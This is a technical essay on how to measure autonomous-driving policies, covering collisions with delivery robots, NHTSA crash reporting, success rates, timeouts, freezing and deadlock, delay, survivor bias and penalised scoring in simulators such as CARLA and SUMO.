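Policy B hits fewer robots because it meets half as many, which may be because its cars often wait at the entrance to the junction. However, it is a third more likely to hit each robot it meets. The collision count indicates how many robots the whole system will destroy, while the rate per encounter indicates how well the policy handles a robot in front of it.

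The number of collisions per encounter also depends on how an encounter is defined. If an encounter meant that a car came within two metres of a robot, a policy that kept a greater distance would have fewer encounters. Its collisions per encounter could then rise even though it was driving more safely.

After the Tallinn crash, Starship routed its robots around the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record. This reduces encounters there but doesn't change how a robot reads the signal. It may still be an improvement if the new routes don't have equally confusing crossings.

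### Weighting by severity

A count by type still ignores how hard each impact was. An alternative is to weight each collision by the harm it would be expected to do:

expected injuries = P(v₁) + P(v₂) + …

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the impact speeds, and P(v) is the chance that an impact at speed v seriously injures someone. Researchers can estimate P from real crashes. It is usually an S-shaped curve, low at walking pace and then rising steeply. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk to a pedestrian is 0.7% at 10 km/h and 50% at 50 km/h. One impact at 50 km/h then counts as much as about 70 at 10 km/h. If impacts were weighted by energy, it would count as much as only 25. An injury curve is better for measuring harm to people, though energy may be a reasonable guide to repair costs.

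A robot can't be injured, so most vehicle-robot collisions get a weight close to zero if P covers only the people actually involved. Researchers can instead give the collision the weight it would have if the car had hit a pedestrian, since a car that fails to brake for a small, slow machine might also fail to brake for a child. But a car may well leave more room for something that its software classifies as a person, and in the Los Angeles collision Waymo's software had classified the robot as an inanimate object. How often a policy hits robots is therefore weak evidence of how often it would hit people, unless someone tests it with both.

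A sensible weight for a collision depends on both the impact speed and who or what was hit. On the same day as the ambulance crash in Hollywood, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the car hit the child at under 6 mph, not much faster than the car that hit the Serve robot. NHTSA (2026) recorded one injury and opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Waymo argued that a human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, an impact with more than five times the energy. If that estimate is right, the argument about severity is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the car should have been going slower near a school.

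Companies can also sort real crashes by outcome, without estimating a curve. Waymo (2025) focuses its public safety data on crashes with a serious injury or worse, an airbag deployment, or any reported injury. The collision with the Serve robot caused no reported injury and was almost certainly too slow to set off an airbag, so it would fall outside all three groups. These groups make sense for measuring harm to people, but a fleet could often have collisions like this one without affecting the data on them.

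A simulator can record the speed and type of every impact, so researchers don't need to choose how to weight collisions. They could publish the vehicle-robot collision count alongside the impact speeds and let readers apply their own weights.

### Who has to report a collision

In the United States, the main federal rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. It requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A crash means physical contact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including any in which a vehicle strikes a "vulnerable road user". NHTSA applies that term only to people, so it excludes robots.

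The table applies these rules to several events. It assumes that any robotaxi belongs to a named company and was driving itself.

| Event | Does NHTSA require a report? |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian and injures them | Yes, within five days |
| A robotaxi drives into a robot and damages it slightly | Yes, by the middle of the following month |
| A robotaxi touches a robot without damaging anything | No |
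| A robot runs into a stationary robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage | Unclear |
| A human driver hits a pavement robot | Probably not |
| A human-driven bus brakes for a robot, misses it, and passengers fall | No |

The fourth case is unclear because of an exemption for minor damage. A company doesn't have to report damage under $1,000 if another vehicle ran into its car, but it does if its car was the only vehicle involved. The order doesn't settle whether a delivery robot is a "vehicle" for this purpose. It defines a *motor* vehicle as one made primarily for use on public roads, which probably excludes robots designed for pavements. For the same reason, a robot's operator probably doesn't have to report a collision with a human driver, even if the operator is one of the named companies. Those companies include Avride, Nuro and Refraction.ai, which have all worked on delivery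 robots or vehicles.

Damage can also determine whether a collision must be reported. If TechCrunch was right that the Los Angeles collision damaged neither machine, it didn't meet the definition of a crash, which has stayed essentially the same since 2021. Waymo, however, recorded damage to both and reported the collision.

Even when a company files a report, the collision can be hard to find. In the copy published by Platform Aeronaut, the field for what the car hit contains only "Other, see Narrative". A researcher looking for collisions with robots therefore has to search the written descriptions, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of those confidential. Police records are unlikely to help, because most collisions with robots damage only property, and Waymo notes that California's police data systematically under-report such crashes.

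The federal reports also lack a measure of exposure. In *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a notice published in May 2026, NHTSA declined to add fleet mileage to the order and said that the programme is not designed for like-for-like comparisons. It also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. Even with mileage, calculating a rate per encounter would require knowing how often cars and robots meet. NHTSA is keeping the order unchanged for now and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

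## Success rate and trips that neither crash nor arrive

The success rate is the usual check on policies that avoid crashes by never arriving. But researchers choose both the time limit and which mistakes on the way cancel a success.

### Which mistakes cancel a success

Leng and colleagues define success leniently. A trip succeeds if the car reaches its target point within 25 seconds without a collision, no matter how it drives on the way. They count leaving the road as a collision.

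Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark in the CARLA simulator, is much stricter. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 traffic situations (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025, *PlanT 2.0*). According to *SafeDrive* (2026), a route counts as a success only if the car arrives in time without any infractions. The car therefore needs a full driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. If a car runs one red light and then arrives, it gets 70% of the full score, but the route doesn't count as a success.

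The table applies both definitions to the same trips, although Leng and colleagues' own junction has no traffic lights to run.

| What happens | Leng and colleagues | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| The car arrives without breaking any rule | Success | Success |
| It runs a red light and arrives | Success | Failure |
| It misses a cyclist by ten centimetres and arrives | Success | Success |
| It scrapes another car | Collision | Failure |
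| It waits until time runs out | Unfinished | Failure |

Papers don't all describe Bench2Drive's success rule the same way. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) requires the car to obey all traffic rules, whereas *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) rules out only "safety-critical infractions". Both papers probably used the benchmark's own code, so their results may still be comparable. But a new test based on the looser description could pass cars that the official test fails.

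A strict success rate also falls as routes get longer. Gerstenecker and colleagues' policy succeeded on 83.8% of Bench2Drive routes, each built around one difficult situation. If each route contained five such situations and failures were independent, the policy would succeed on about 41% of routes (0.838⁵).

### How long the car gets

Without a time limit, a stuck car would keep the simulation running forever. But the length of the limit can decide which policy looks better. Suppose a patient policy and a bold one wait to cross a junction, and crossing takes six seconds. Each second, the patient policy has a 10% chance of seeing a gap it accepts, and it never crashes. The bold policy accepts smaller gaps, so its chance is 30%, but 5% of its crossings end in a crash. With a limit of T seconds, each has T − 6 chances to set off in time. The success rates are

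patient: 1 − 0.9^(T − 6)

bold: 0.95 × (1 − 0.7^(T − 6))

| Time limit | Patient: success | Patient: unfinished | Bold: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 61% | 39% | 91% |
| 25 s | 86% | 14% | 95% |
| 40 s | 97% | 3% | 95% |

The bold policy looks better with a time limit of 15 or 25 seconds and worse with a limit of 40, so the ranking depends on the limit. People sometimes wait longer than 25 seconds to turn left across busy traffic, so a short limit can count a normal wait as a failure. Researchers could avoid this by reporting the share of cars that have arrived by each of several times.

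Bench2Drive results show how much a benchmark's rules might affect success rates. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results under two versions of the benchmark's rules. The first penalises slow driving in the driving score, while the second reports speed separately and gives the car more time. Hydra-NeXt succeeded on 48.2% of routes under the first version and 50.0% under the second, a difference of about four routes. UniAD rose from 9.5% to 16.4%, a gain of about 15 routes, but Hydra-MDP fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.8%. The figures come from different papers and CARLA results vary between runs, so the rules may not explain all of the difference.

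In the same collection, caution appears to have lowered one system's success rate. Of eight systems, SafeDrive had the best score for avoiding at-fault collisions in NAVSIM, 99.5 out of 100, but it succeeded on only 42.4% of Bench2Drive routes. SparseDriveV2 scored 98.5 and succeeded on 70.0%. Wang, Jiang and colleagues say SafeDrive's success rate was low because its caution led to timeouts and penalties for slow driving.

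I̶t is a weak explanation.

SafeDrive made more progress along its route in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, yet those two systems each succeeded on about 50% of Bench2Drive routes. The comparison also uses the version of the rules that leaves slow driving out of the driving score, and it doesn't report the number of timeouts.

### Calculating the unfinished rate

The formula for the unfinished rate, one minus the collision rate minus the success rate, works only if all three rates have the same denominator. Suppose there are 100 simulated runs with four cars each. Two cars crash into each other in 10 runs, all four arrive in 85, and a car gets stuck in the other 5. The unfinished rate per run is 5%. But if a researcher counts collisions per vehicle, as Fan does, the collision rate is 20 out of 400, or 5%. Subtracting that and the 85% success rate from 100% gives an unfinished rate of 10%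 instead of 5%.

The subtraction also fails for Bench2Drive, because the remainder includes cars that arrived after running a red light. Researchers have to count its unfinished trips directly.

Leaving unfinished trips out of the denominator would make timid policies look much better. The timid policy in the opening example had 30 arrivals, 3 collisions and 67 unfinished trips. Excluding the unfinished trips would raise its success rate from 30% to 91% (30 of 33), almost the same as the bold policy's 92%. *WZPlanner* (2026), which tests four driving systems on 228 runs each, mostly through roadworks, avoids this problem. It counts runs that end because the car is blocked or leaves its route, and excludes no run for poor driving.

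### Five algorithms at one junction

Leng and colleagues report all three outcomes for five algorithms. They trained each algorithm five times, for 10,000 episodes each time, and tested it on 500 episodes of each manoeuvre at their junction without traffic lights.

PPO-RS and SAC-RS are the standard algorithms proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic with an added penalty for getting very close to another car. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) and SAC-Lag train with an explicit limit on risk. The researchers' own method, ARSAC, also checks each action for risk before the car carries it out. Each cell gives the percentages of collisions, successes and unfinished trips, in that order.

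| Algorithm | Left turn | Straight on | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 38.4 / 61.6 / 0.0 | 20.8 / 79.2 / 0.0 | 18.6 / 81.0 / 0.4 |
| PPO-RS | 31.4 / 68.6 / 0.0 | 14.4 / 85.6 / 0.0 | 16.8 / 82.4 / 0.8 |
| SAC-RS | 17.6 / 80.8 / 1.6 | 12.8 / 86.2 / 1.0 | 10.6 / 87.8 / 1.6 |
| SAC-Lag | 17.4 / 80.4 / 2.2 | 11.6 / 87.2 / 1.2 | 8.8 / 89.6 / 1.6 |
| ARSAC | 2.8 / 95.8 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 98.4 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 99.6 / 0.0 |

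CPO never ran out of time on a left turn, but it crashed in 38.4% of them. ARSAC ran out of time on 1.4% of left turns and crashed in 2.8%. A low timeout rate by itself therefore doesn't show that a policy is good, since a policy can achieve it by rushing, and a trip that ends in a crash can't also run out of time.

Leng and colleagues say unfinished trips typically come from overcautious driving. That is plausible here, but a trip counts as unfinished whenever the car neither crashes nor arrives, for example because it takes the wrong exit. They also list failure to reach the destination among the effects of driving too fast.

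They also tested ARSAC's two main parts separately. The first is a safety module, in which a network estimates the future risk of each action. If the estimate is above a limit, the program adjusts the acceleration and steering in up to 50 small steps to lower it. The second is an attention mechanism, which helps the policy pick out the cars that matter. These are the results for left turns.

| Version | Collisions | Successes | Unfinished |
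|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic alone | 20.4% | 79.2% | 0.4% |
| With the safety module | 13.2% | 84.2% | 2.6% |
| With the attention mechanism | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| With both | 2.8% | 95.8% | 1.4% |

In 500 left turns, the safety module alone reduced collisions by 36, increased successes by 25 and left 11 more trips unfinished. When the policy already had the attention mechanism, adding the module reduced collisions by 10 but increased successes by only 3, with 7 more trips unfinished. These last differences are small compared with the variation in the results, so the exact split is uncertain.

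One possible reason for the extra unfinished trips is that the module treats other cars as 20% to 50% larger than they are when it predicts collisions, which could make some usable gaps look too small. But on the other two manoeuvres, adding the module to soft actor-critic reduced both collisions and unfinished trips. When the car was going straight on, for example, collisions fell from 14.6% to 5.4% and unfinished trips from 2.2% to 1.4%.

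### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied robots that get stuck in crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, adds that the robot may instead make unnecessary manoeuvres.

Suppose three people are walking in a passage six metres wide. For every second the planner predicts ahead, the uncertainty in each person's position grows by half a metre to either side. Two seconds ahead, each person could be anywhere in a band two metres wide. If they are evenly spaced, the three bands cover the whole passage and the planner finds no safe path, although the people take up only about a quarter of the width. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion".

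Better predictions shrink the bands, but that paper argues that even perfect predictions of each person's path wouldn't solve the problem. People in a crowd make room for each other as they move. A planner that ignores this finds no gap, because the gap opens only once the robot starts moving. Drivers merging into dense traffic face the same situation.

Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, note that actions that depend on other drivers' cooperation increase the chance of a crash when that cooperation fails. They also warn that overcautious automated cars can cause congestion. The rate of unfinished trips for one car doesn't include delays to the people behind it.

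Learned policies can freeze too, according to *L2B* (2020), which discusses reinforcement learning for robots in crowds. Freezing may also result from the reward rather than the predictions. For example, Bouton and colleagues' car stayed at its starting position when the collision penalty was too high.

*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the usual definition of freezing is too narrow because it covers only a complete stop. The paper also counts milder overcaution, such as an automated car creeping across a junction. The unfinished rate misses most of this milder behavior. Under a 25-second limit, a car that creeps across in 24 seconds counts as a success, and its hesitation affects only the delay.

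### Deadlock

One overcautious vehicle is enough for freezing, but a deadlock needs at least two road users, each waiting for the other. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, present a system, CoSafe, that detects deadlocks and tries to resolve them. A roadside computer receives the positions and planned paths of automated cars by radio and tracks other road users with its own sensors. It then looks for deadlocks in three steps:

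1. It marks a vehicle as stalled if its speed stays below 0.1 m/s for a set period without a red light or stop sign to explain it.
2. It checks whether the strip of road the stalled vehicle wants to use overlaps with the strip another road user needs over the next three seconds. If so, it records that the first is waiting for the second. For the stalled vehicle, it uses the path from just before the stop, because a stationary car's current path goes nowhere.
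3. It looks for circles. If A is waiting for B and B is waiting for A, or a longer chain leads back to A, the automated cars in the circle are in deadlock.

A stopped car that isn't waiting for another road user counts as "stalling" instead. An overly cautious car that waits for a gap in a steady stream of traffic belongs to neither group, because the cars it is waiting for are moving. CoSafe would flag it only if it stayed stopped when no other road user's path crossed its own.

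To resolve a deadlock, the computer sends the cars paths that don't conflict. The car that would reach the shared patch of road first gets priority, and the computer keeps that order so the cars don't start yielding to each other again. If it can't find such paths, it signals all the cars to brake.

Wang, Lu and colleagues tested CoSafe with seven driving systems on 46 CARLA routes, each with two to eight automated cars among other traffic. Across all seven systems, deadlocks fell from 56 to 18, stalling from 53 to 12 and collisions from 371 to 30. They also tested three of the systems with ARGUS, an earlier safety framework that takes over each car separately.

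| Driving system | Alone | With ARGUS | With CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 collisions, 4 deadlocks | 10 collisions, 6 deadlocks | 2 collisions, 1 deadlock |
| UniAD | 142 collisions, 9 deadlocks | 25 collisions, 18 deadlocks | 12 collisions, 2 deadlocks |
| VAD | 133 collisions, 1 deadlock | 26 collisions, 16 deadlocks | 6 collisions, 5 deadlocks |

ARGUS prevented most of the collisions but increased deadlocks for all three systems, because cars that each decide separately to yield can end up yielding to each other. CoSafe also increased deadlocks for VAD, from 1 to 5. Wang, Lu and colleagues explain that some cars were already too close together for any forward path to work, and CoSafe can't make cars reverse, so it stopped them all. The 127 fewer collisions outweigh the added deadlocks, but someone who looked only at deadlocks would conclude that CoSafe had made VAD worse.

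Two further tests with TCP suggest that the coordination matters. Without deadlock and stalling detection, CoSafe still had only 2 collisions, but it had 9 deadlocks, which was more than TCP had alone. When each flagged car chose its own path, there was 1 deadlock but 82 collisions.

These are counts of events rather than trips, so they can't be used in the formula for the unfinished rate. The standard for success on these routes is also unusually strict, because every automated car has to finish with a full score. If each car had an independent 95% chance of doing so, a route with two cars would succeed 90% of the time and a route with eight only 66%.

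### Trips that the simulator blocks

Some trips remain unfinished because of how the simulator works. Gerstenecker and colleagues describe a deadlock in which their policy waited for a pedestrian to cross while the simulated pedestrian waited for the car to come closer. They solved it by showing the policy only pedestrians who were already moving. That makes sense for the benchmark, but a car that can't see a pedestrian standing at the kerb would be dangerous on a real road.

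CARLA can also end a route if the car stays blocked for too long. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that a car that keeps accelerating after a crash may push its way free and finish the route, which can improve its driving score despite the extra collisions. A car that stays put, as a driver should, risks having its route cut short. An unfinished trip in CARLA can therefore result from a crash rather than from timid driving.

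### What a success can hide

A car can succeed on a route without detecting the traffic around it. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, tested a program that ignored all its sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next point on the route. It succeeded on two of ten Bench2Drive routes, compared with three each for UniAD and VAD. Ten routes are too few for a precise comparison, and the two successes don't show whether the program could avoid a collision.

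The standard controller in Bench2Drive's test software sometimes replaces the policy's steering with its own. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned this feature off, UniAD's successes fell from three to zero, while VAD's stayed at three.

Success rates also hide dangerous behaviour on trips that end well. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) measured this for a simulated robot arm in *When Delay Meets Drift*. They recorded a safety violation whenever the arm moved an unrelated object by more than 2 cm or pressed on something too hard. In each of their 20 test conditions, between 0.5% and 5% of episodes were successful but included a violation. Driving researchers could similarly count near misses separately for successful and failed trips.

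Failures can become more dangerous as well as more frequent. With the arm's camera rotated by 60 degrees, adding a 0.4-second delay cut the success rate from 57% to 6%. The share of failures that included a safety violation rose from 44% to 62%, which the success rate alone doesn't measure.

For cars, similar success rates can come from opposite problems. In the CoSafe tests without a safety framework, VAD succeeded on 13.0% of routes and Autoware on 15.6%. VAD had 133 collisions and 1 deadlock, while Autoware had 2 collisions and 21 deadlocks. Autoware's percentages suggest that it ran only 32 of the 46 routes, but that doesn't explain such a large difference. VAD's cars mostly reached their destinations after hitting things, while Autoware's mostly got stuck. An engineer would need to make VAD drive more cautiously and Autoware less cautiously.

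## Delay and the effect of unfinished trips on it

A car can complete a trip successfully and still keep its passengers far longer than necessary. Delay measures the lost time:

delay = actual travel time − free-flow travel time

The free-flow travel time is how long the same trip would take on an empty road, so it depends on the speed assumed for that road. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) notes in its *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume VI* that some analysts use the speed limit and others the average speed in very light traffic. On a 300-metre trip, lowering the assumed speed from 50 to 40 km/h removes about 5 seconds of delay, even though the cars drive exactly as before. FHWA recommends using the speed limit or the highest safe speed, whichever is lower, so that slowing down for a bend doesn't count as delay.

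Suppose two cars each travel 300 metres across a junction, with a free-flow speed of 10 m/s. One stops at the entrance for 20 seconds and then drives normally. The other creeps towards the junction without stopping. The measures below ignore the time for braking and accelerating.

| | Car that stops | Car that creeps |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 50 s | 50 s |
| Delay | 20 s | 20 s |
| Waiting time | 20 s | 0 s |
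| Average speed | 6 m/s | 6 m/s |

The creeping car has zero waiting time because SUMO counts only time spent at or below 0.1 m/s, according to its *TripInfo* page. SUMO's closest measure to delay is "time loss", the time a car loses by driving below its ideal speed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses time loss as a substitute for delay.

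Leng and colleagues report average speed over the episode instead of delay. Soft actor-critic had a higher average speed than their own method on left turns, although it crashed in about a fifth of them. Average speed is also uninformative in a complete jam, because it stays at zero while the cars' delay keeps growing.

Throughput is the number of vehicles that get through per hour. On a quiet road it depends almost entirely on how many vehicles arrive, so a hesitant policy can have the same throughput as a quick one while making every passenger late.

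### Whose delay

A hesitant car also delays the traffic behind it. Suppose cars reach a junction every 4 seconds, the tested car hesitates for 10 seconds before crossing, and the cars behind it can then cross 2 seconds apart. The next four cars are delayed by 8, 6, 4 and 2 seconds, and the fifth isn't delayed. The total delay is 30 seconds, so measuring only the tested car's 10 seconds misses two thirds of it.

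Averaging the delay over all the affected cars can make the hesitation look milder. The five delayed cars lost an average of 6 seconds each, which is less than the tested car lost. The total delay is therefore worth reporting too.

Studies of traffic that mixes automated and human-driven cars don't always use the same vehicles for every metric. *EnduRL* (Poudel, Li and Heaslip, 2023) measured throughput and fuel economy across all vehicles, but measured stability, for example how much a car's acceleration varied, only for the automated cars.

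*Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2025) reports delay separately for human-driven and automated cars at a simulated junction, where a trained controller sets the traffic signals and assigns lanes. Human-driven cars had 1.59 times the delay of automated cars, a difference that an average over all cars would hide.

They also varied the share of automated cars, with 20 simulation runs for each share.

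| Automated cars | Total delay (mean) | Standard deviation | Vehicles per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,381 s | 727 s | 56.5 |
| 20% | 2,931 s | 622 s | 56.0 |
| 40% | 3,207 s | 714 s | 55.6 |
| 60% | 3,088 s | 928 s | 56.0 |
| 80% | 3,172 s | 997 s | 56.0 |
| 100% | 3,307 s | 738 s | 56.3 |

Delay was lowest with 20% automated cars. Sekar and Nezamoddini suggest that a few automated cars smooth the flow of traffic. But the runs varied so much that chance could explain the pattern. The 450-second gap between 0% and 20% is about 2.1 times its standard error, which would be modest evidence of a real difference if only those two shares had been tested. But it is the largest of the 15 gaps between the six shares tested, and the largest of 15 is often that big by chance. Throughput was nearly constant, so the lower delay probably didn't come from letting fewer cars through.

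Elsewhere, the paper reports that its controller cut delay by 65.9% when the share of automated cars rose from 0% to 100%, whereas the table shows a cut of 2%. The larger figure comes from a separate comparison of control methods, but a gap of that size is still hard to explain. The table is the better evidence because it gives the spread between runs.

### How unfinished trips distort the average

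An unfinished trip has no arrival time, so the average time to reach the goal covers only finished trips. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) reports this average for three robot policies with success rates of 84%, 65% and 52%. The third policy's average therefore covers only about half of its trips.

The missing trips are usually the difficult ones, and statisticians call the resulting error survivor bias. In the invented example below, two policies attempt the same ten trips, in order of increasing traffic. Each trip takes 10 seconds on an empty road, and the time limit is 60 seconds.

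| Trip | Delay, steady policy | Delay, hesitant policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 2 s |
| 2 | 1 s | 3 s |
| 3 | 2 s | 4 s |
| 4 | 3 s | 5 s |
| 5 | 4 s | 6 s |
| 6 | 8 s | Unfinished |
| 7 | 12 s | Unfinished |
| 8 | 18 s | Unfinished |
| 9 | 25 s | Unfinished |
| 10 | 36 s | Unfinished |
| **Mean of completed trips** | **11 s** | **4 s** |

The hesitant policy is slower than the steady policy on every trip it finishes, yet its average delay is much lower. Heavy traffic on trips 6 to 10 would delay any car, but the hesitant policy never finishes those trips, so its average covers only trips 1 to 5. The steady policy does finish them, and the long delays raise its average. Failing more often could even improve the hesitant policy's average, which would fall to 3.5 seconds if it also got stuck on trip 5.

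One partial fix is to compare only the trips that both policies finish. The steady policy's average delay is then 2.2 seconds, against 4 for the hesitant one. This ranks the policies correctly but leaves out the trips in heavy traffic, where they differ most.

Survivor bias can favour the slower policy. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) reports that cars using a new method, MAPS, took an average of 7.8 simulation steps to cross a junction, compared with 12.7 and 13.2 for two older methods. MAPS succeeded in every test, while the older methods succeeded in 65% and 69%. If the averages leave out crashed trips, and crashes happened mostly in difficult traffic, the older methods were slower even though their averages covered easier trips.

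### Charging for unfinished trips

Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare programs that solve hard puzzles, because some runs hit the time limit. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a tool for tuning such programs, gives each failed run a fixed penalty. The result is the penalised average runtime, or PAR. For driving, with N trips, U of them unfinished, and a time limit L, it would be

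PAR-k = (total time of completed trips + k × L × U) ÷ N

*ParamILS* uses a penalty factor k of 10, which makes the score PAR10. In the ten-trip example, each unfinished trip then counts as 600 seconds. The steady policy averages 21 seconds of travel time and the hesitant one averages 307.

The choice of k can change the ranking. Suppose one policy finishes 95 of 100 trips in an average of 20 seconds, and another finishes 98 in an average of 24 seconds, again with a 60-second limit. With k = 1, the quicker policy ranks first, with 22.0 seconds against 24.7. With k = 10, it ranks second, with 49.0 seconds against 35.5. The order switches when k is about 2.5.

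Researchers can check for this by trying several values of k. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares three programs with k set to 1, 2 and 10, and their order is the same for all three values.

The factor can also come from data. *Learning to Select SAT Encodings for Pseudo-Boolean and Linear Integer Constraints* (2023) gives a reason to use a factor of 10. On problems that every tested set-up solved in time but none solved in under a minute, the slowest set-up took on average 9.18 times as long as the fastest. For a car, a more natural basis would be how long it takes someone to rescue it. If that takes five minutes, the penalty for an unfinished trip should be about five minutes, whatever the simulator's time limit is.

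Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, criticise PAR because its penalty factor is arbitrary and because a longer time limit can improve the score of an unchanged program. For example, a trip that needs 70 seconds scores 600 under PAR10 with a 60-second limit, but 70 with an 80-second limit.

They propose scoring each run by how much the user values getting the result at that time. To score arriving after three minutes, one could ask a passenger to choose between that and a gamble between arriving immediately and never arriving. If the passenger would accept the gamble only when the chance of arriving is at least 80%, three minutes scores 0.8. This replaces the arbitrary factor with users' preferences, but someone still has to supply those preferences, and passengers will disagree.

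### Stopping the clock

Another option is to count every trip only up to a chosen time τ. Medical researchers use this *restricted mean* to compare how long patients survive. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe it as the area under the survival curve up to the chosen time. For driving, let T be a trip's travel time and S(t) the share of cars still on their way after t seconds. Then

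restricted mean = average of min(T, τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt

With τ = 60 seconds, the steady policy scores 21 seconds and the hesitant one 37. This score is the same as PAR with k = 1. It needs no penalty factor, but a car that never arrives counts the same as one that arrives right at the cutoff. With τ = 20 seconds, the scores are 15.9 and 17.0, so the policies look nearly equal. The cutoff should therefore be late enough to include any delay that passengers would care about.

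### Success weighted by completion time

Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, combine arrival and speed in a score between 0 and 1:

SCT = S × T ÷ max(C, T)

S is 1 if the robot or car succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, C is the time it took, and T is the fastest possible time. Yokoyama and colleagues considered averaging the time of successful trips instead, but rejected this because the average doesn't show how well the robot could have done and can't be compared between sets of trips of different lengths.

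With T set to the free-flow time of 10 seconds, the steady policy scores 0.60 and the hesitant one scores 0.36. This score requires calculating T for every trip. In heavy traffic, it may be impossible for any car to match the free-flow time, so even a perfect policy can score well below 1.

The score is also much more sensitive to short delays than to long ones. An increase from 11 to 14 seconds lowers the score by 0.19 points, but an increase from 46 to 60 seconds lowers it by only 0.05. A researcher who cares mostly about cars that block a junction for a long time should use a different measure.

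### Why a crash is not just a long delay

A crash also prevents a car from arriving, so all these formulas could treat it like an unfinished trip. Suppose the steady policy crashes 15 seconds into trip 10 instead of arriving after 46 seconds. The crash improves the policy's score whether the average leaves out the crashed trip or uses the length of every episode. In the first case, mean delay falls from 11 to 8.2 seconds, and in the second, mean episode length falls from 21 to 17.9 seconds.

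A fixed penalty prevents this but lets time saved on other trips offset a crash. Under PAR10 with a 60-second limit, a crash counts as ten minutes. A policy that saved one second per trip could crash once more in every 1,000 trips and still get a better score. Success weighted by completion time has a similar flaw. If waiting for a safe gap would score 0.2 and pulling out immediately would score 0.9, pulling out has the higher expected score unless the risk of a crash is above 78%.

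The comparison with puzzle-solving also fails here. Graham and colleagues assume that a program either returns a correct answer or keeps running, so its only fault is slowness. A stuck car mostly delays people, whereas a crash can injure someone outside the car. Researchers could make the penalty for a crash enormous, but the score would then mostly reflect their view of how bad crashes are rather than delay.

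A better approach is to treat arrival and collision as *competing risks*, so once one happens, the other can't. The term comes from medical statistics, where a patient who dies can't go on to start a treatment. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* uses the idea to study how soon patients began antiretroviral treatment, which, like arrival, is a good outcome. For driving, researchers can pick several times and report how many cars have arrived, how many have crashed and how many are still on their way at each. These are the figures for the ten trips, including the steady policy's crash.

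| | After 20 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| Steady policy | 6 arrived, 1 crashed, 3 on their way | 9 arrived, 1 crashed |
| Hesitant policy | 5 arrived, 5 on their way | 5 arrived, 5 on their way |

This doesn't require anyone to decide how many seconds of delay a crash should count as. But it doesn't give a single score, so readers have to weigh one crash against five stuck cars themselves.

Crashed cars have to stay in the total when calculating the share of cars that arrive. If 20 of 100 cars crash after 5 seconds, 60 arrive after 10, and 20 get stuck, that share is 60%. Standard survival methods can remove patients whom researchers lose track of, assuming that they fare like everyone else. Removing the crashed cars in the same way would raise the share to 75% (60 of 80), as if most of them would have arrived later.

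At the simulated junction in *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), cars that collide restart at a random entrance with a new route. Their interrupted trips never finish, so an average travel time would leave them out. The paper instead adds a point for every exit and subtracts one for every collision.

### Simulator settings that hide delay

Under SUMO's default settings, two cars that would have waited for each other forever can have a delay of only about five minutes. If a car at the front of a queue stays below 0.1 m/s for 300 seconds, SUMO treats this as gridlock and "teleports" the car to the next free road on its route. If there is no room there, SUMO keeps the car off the road and advances it along its route at each road's average speed until there is space. A car that reaches the end of its route this way disappears from the simulation.

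The timer restarts whenever the car goes faster than 0.1 m/s, so a car that inches forward every few minutes may never teleport.

Collisions can also shorten trips. When two cars collide, SUMO by default immediately moves the rear car to the next road on its route, so that car may arrive sooner than if it had braked and waited.

Researchers can turn off teleporting for gridlock by setting the time threshold to a negative number. They can also check how often it happens in SUMO's *Statistic Output*, which counts teleports by cause. The "yield" count is the most informative for a timid policy, because it covers cars on a minor road that never found a gap.

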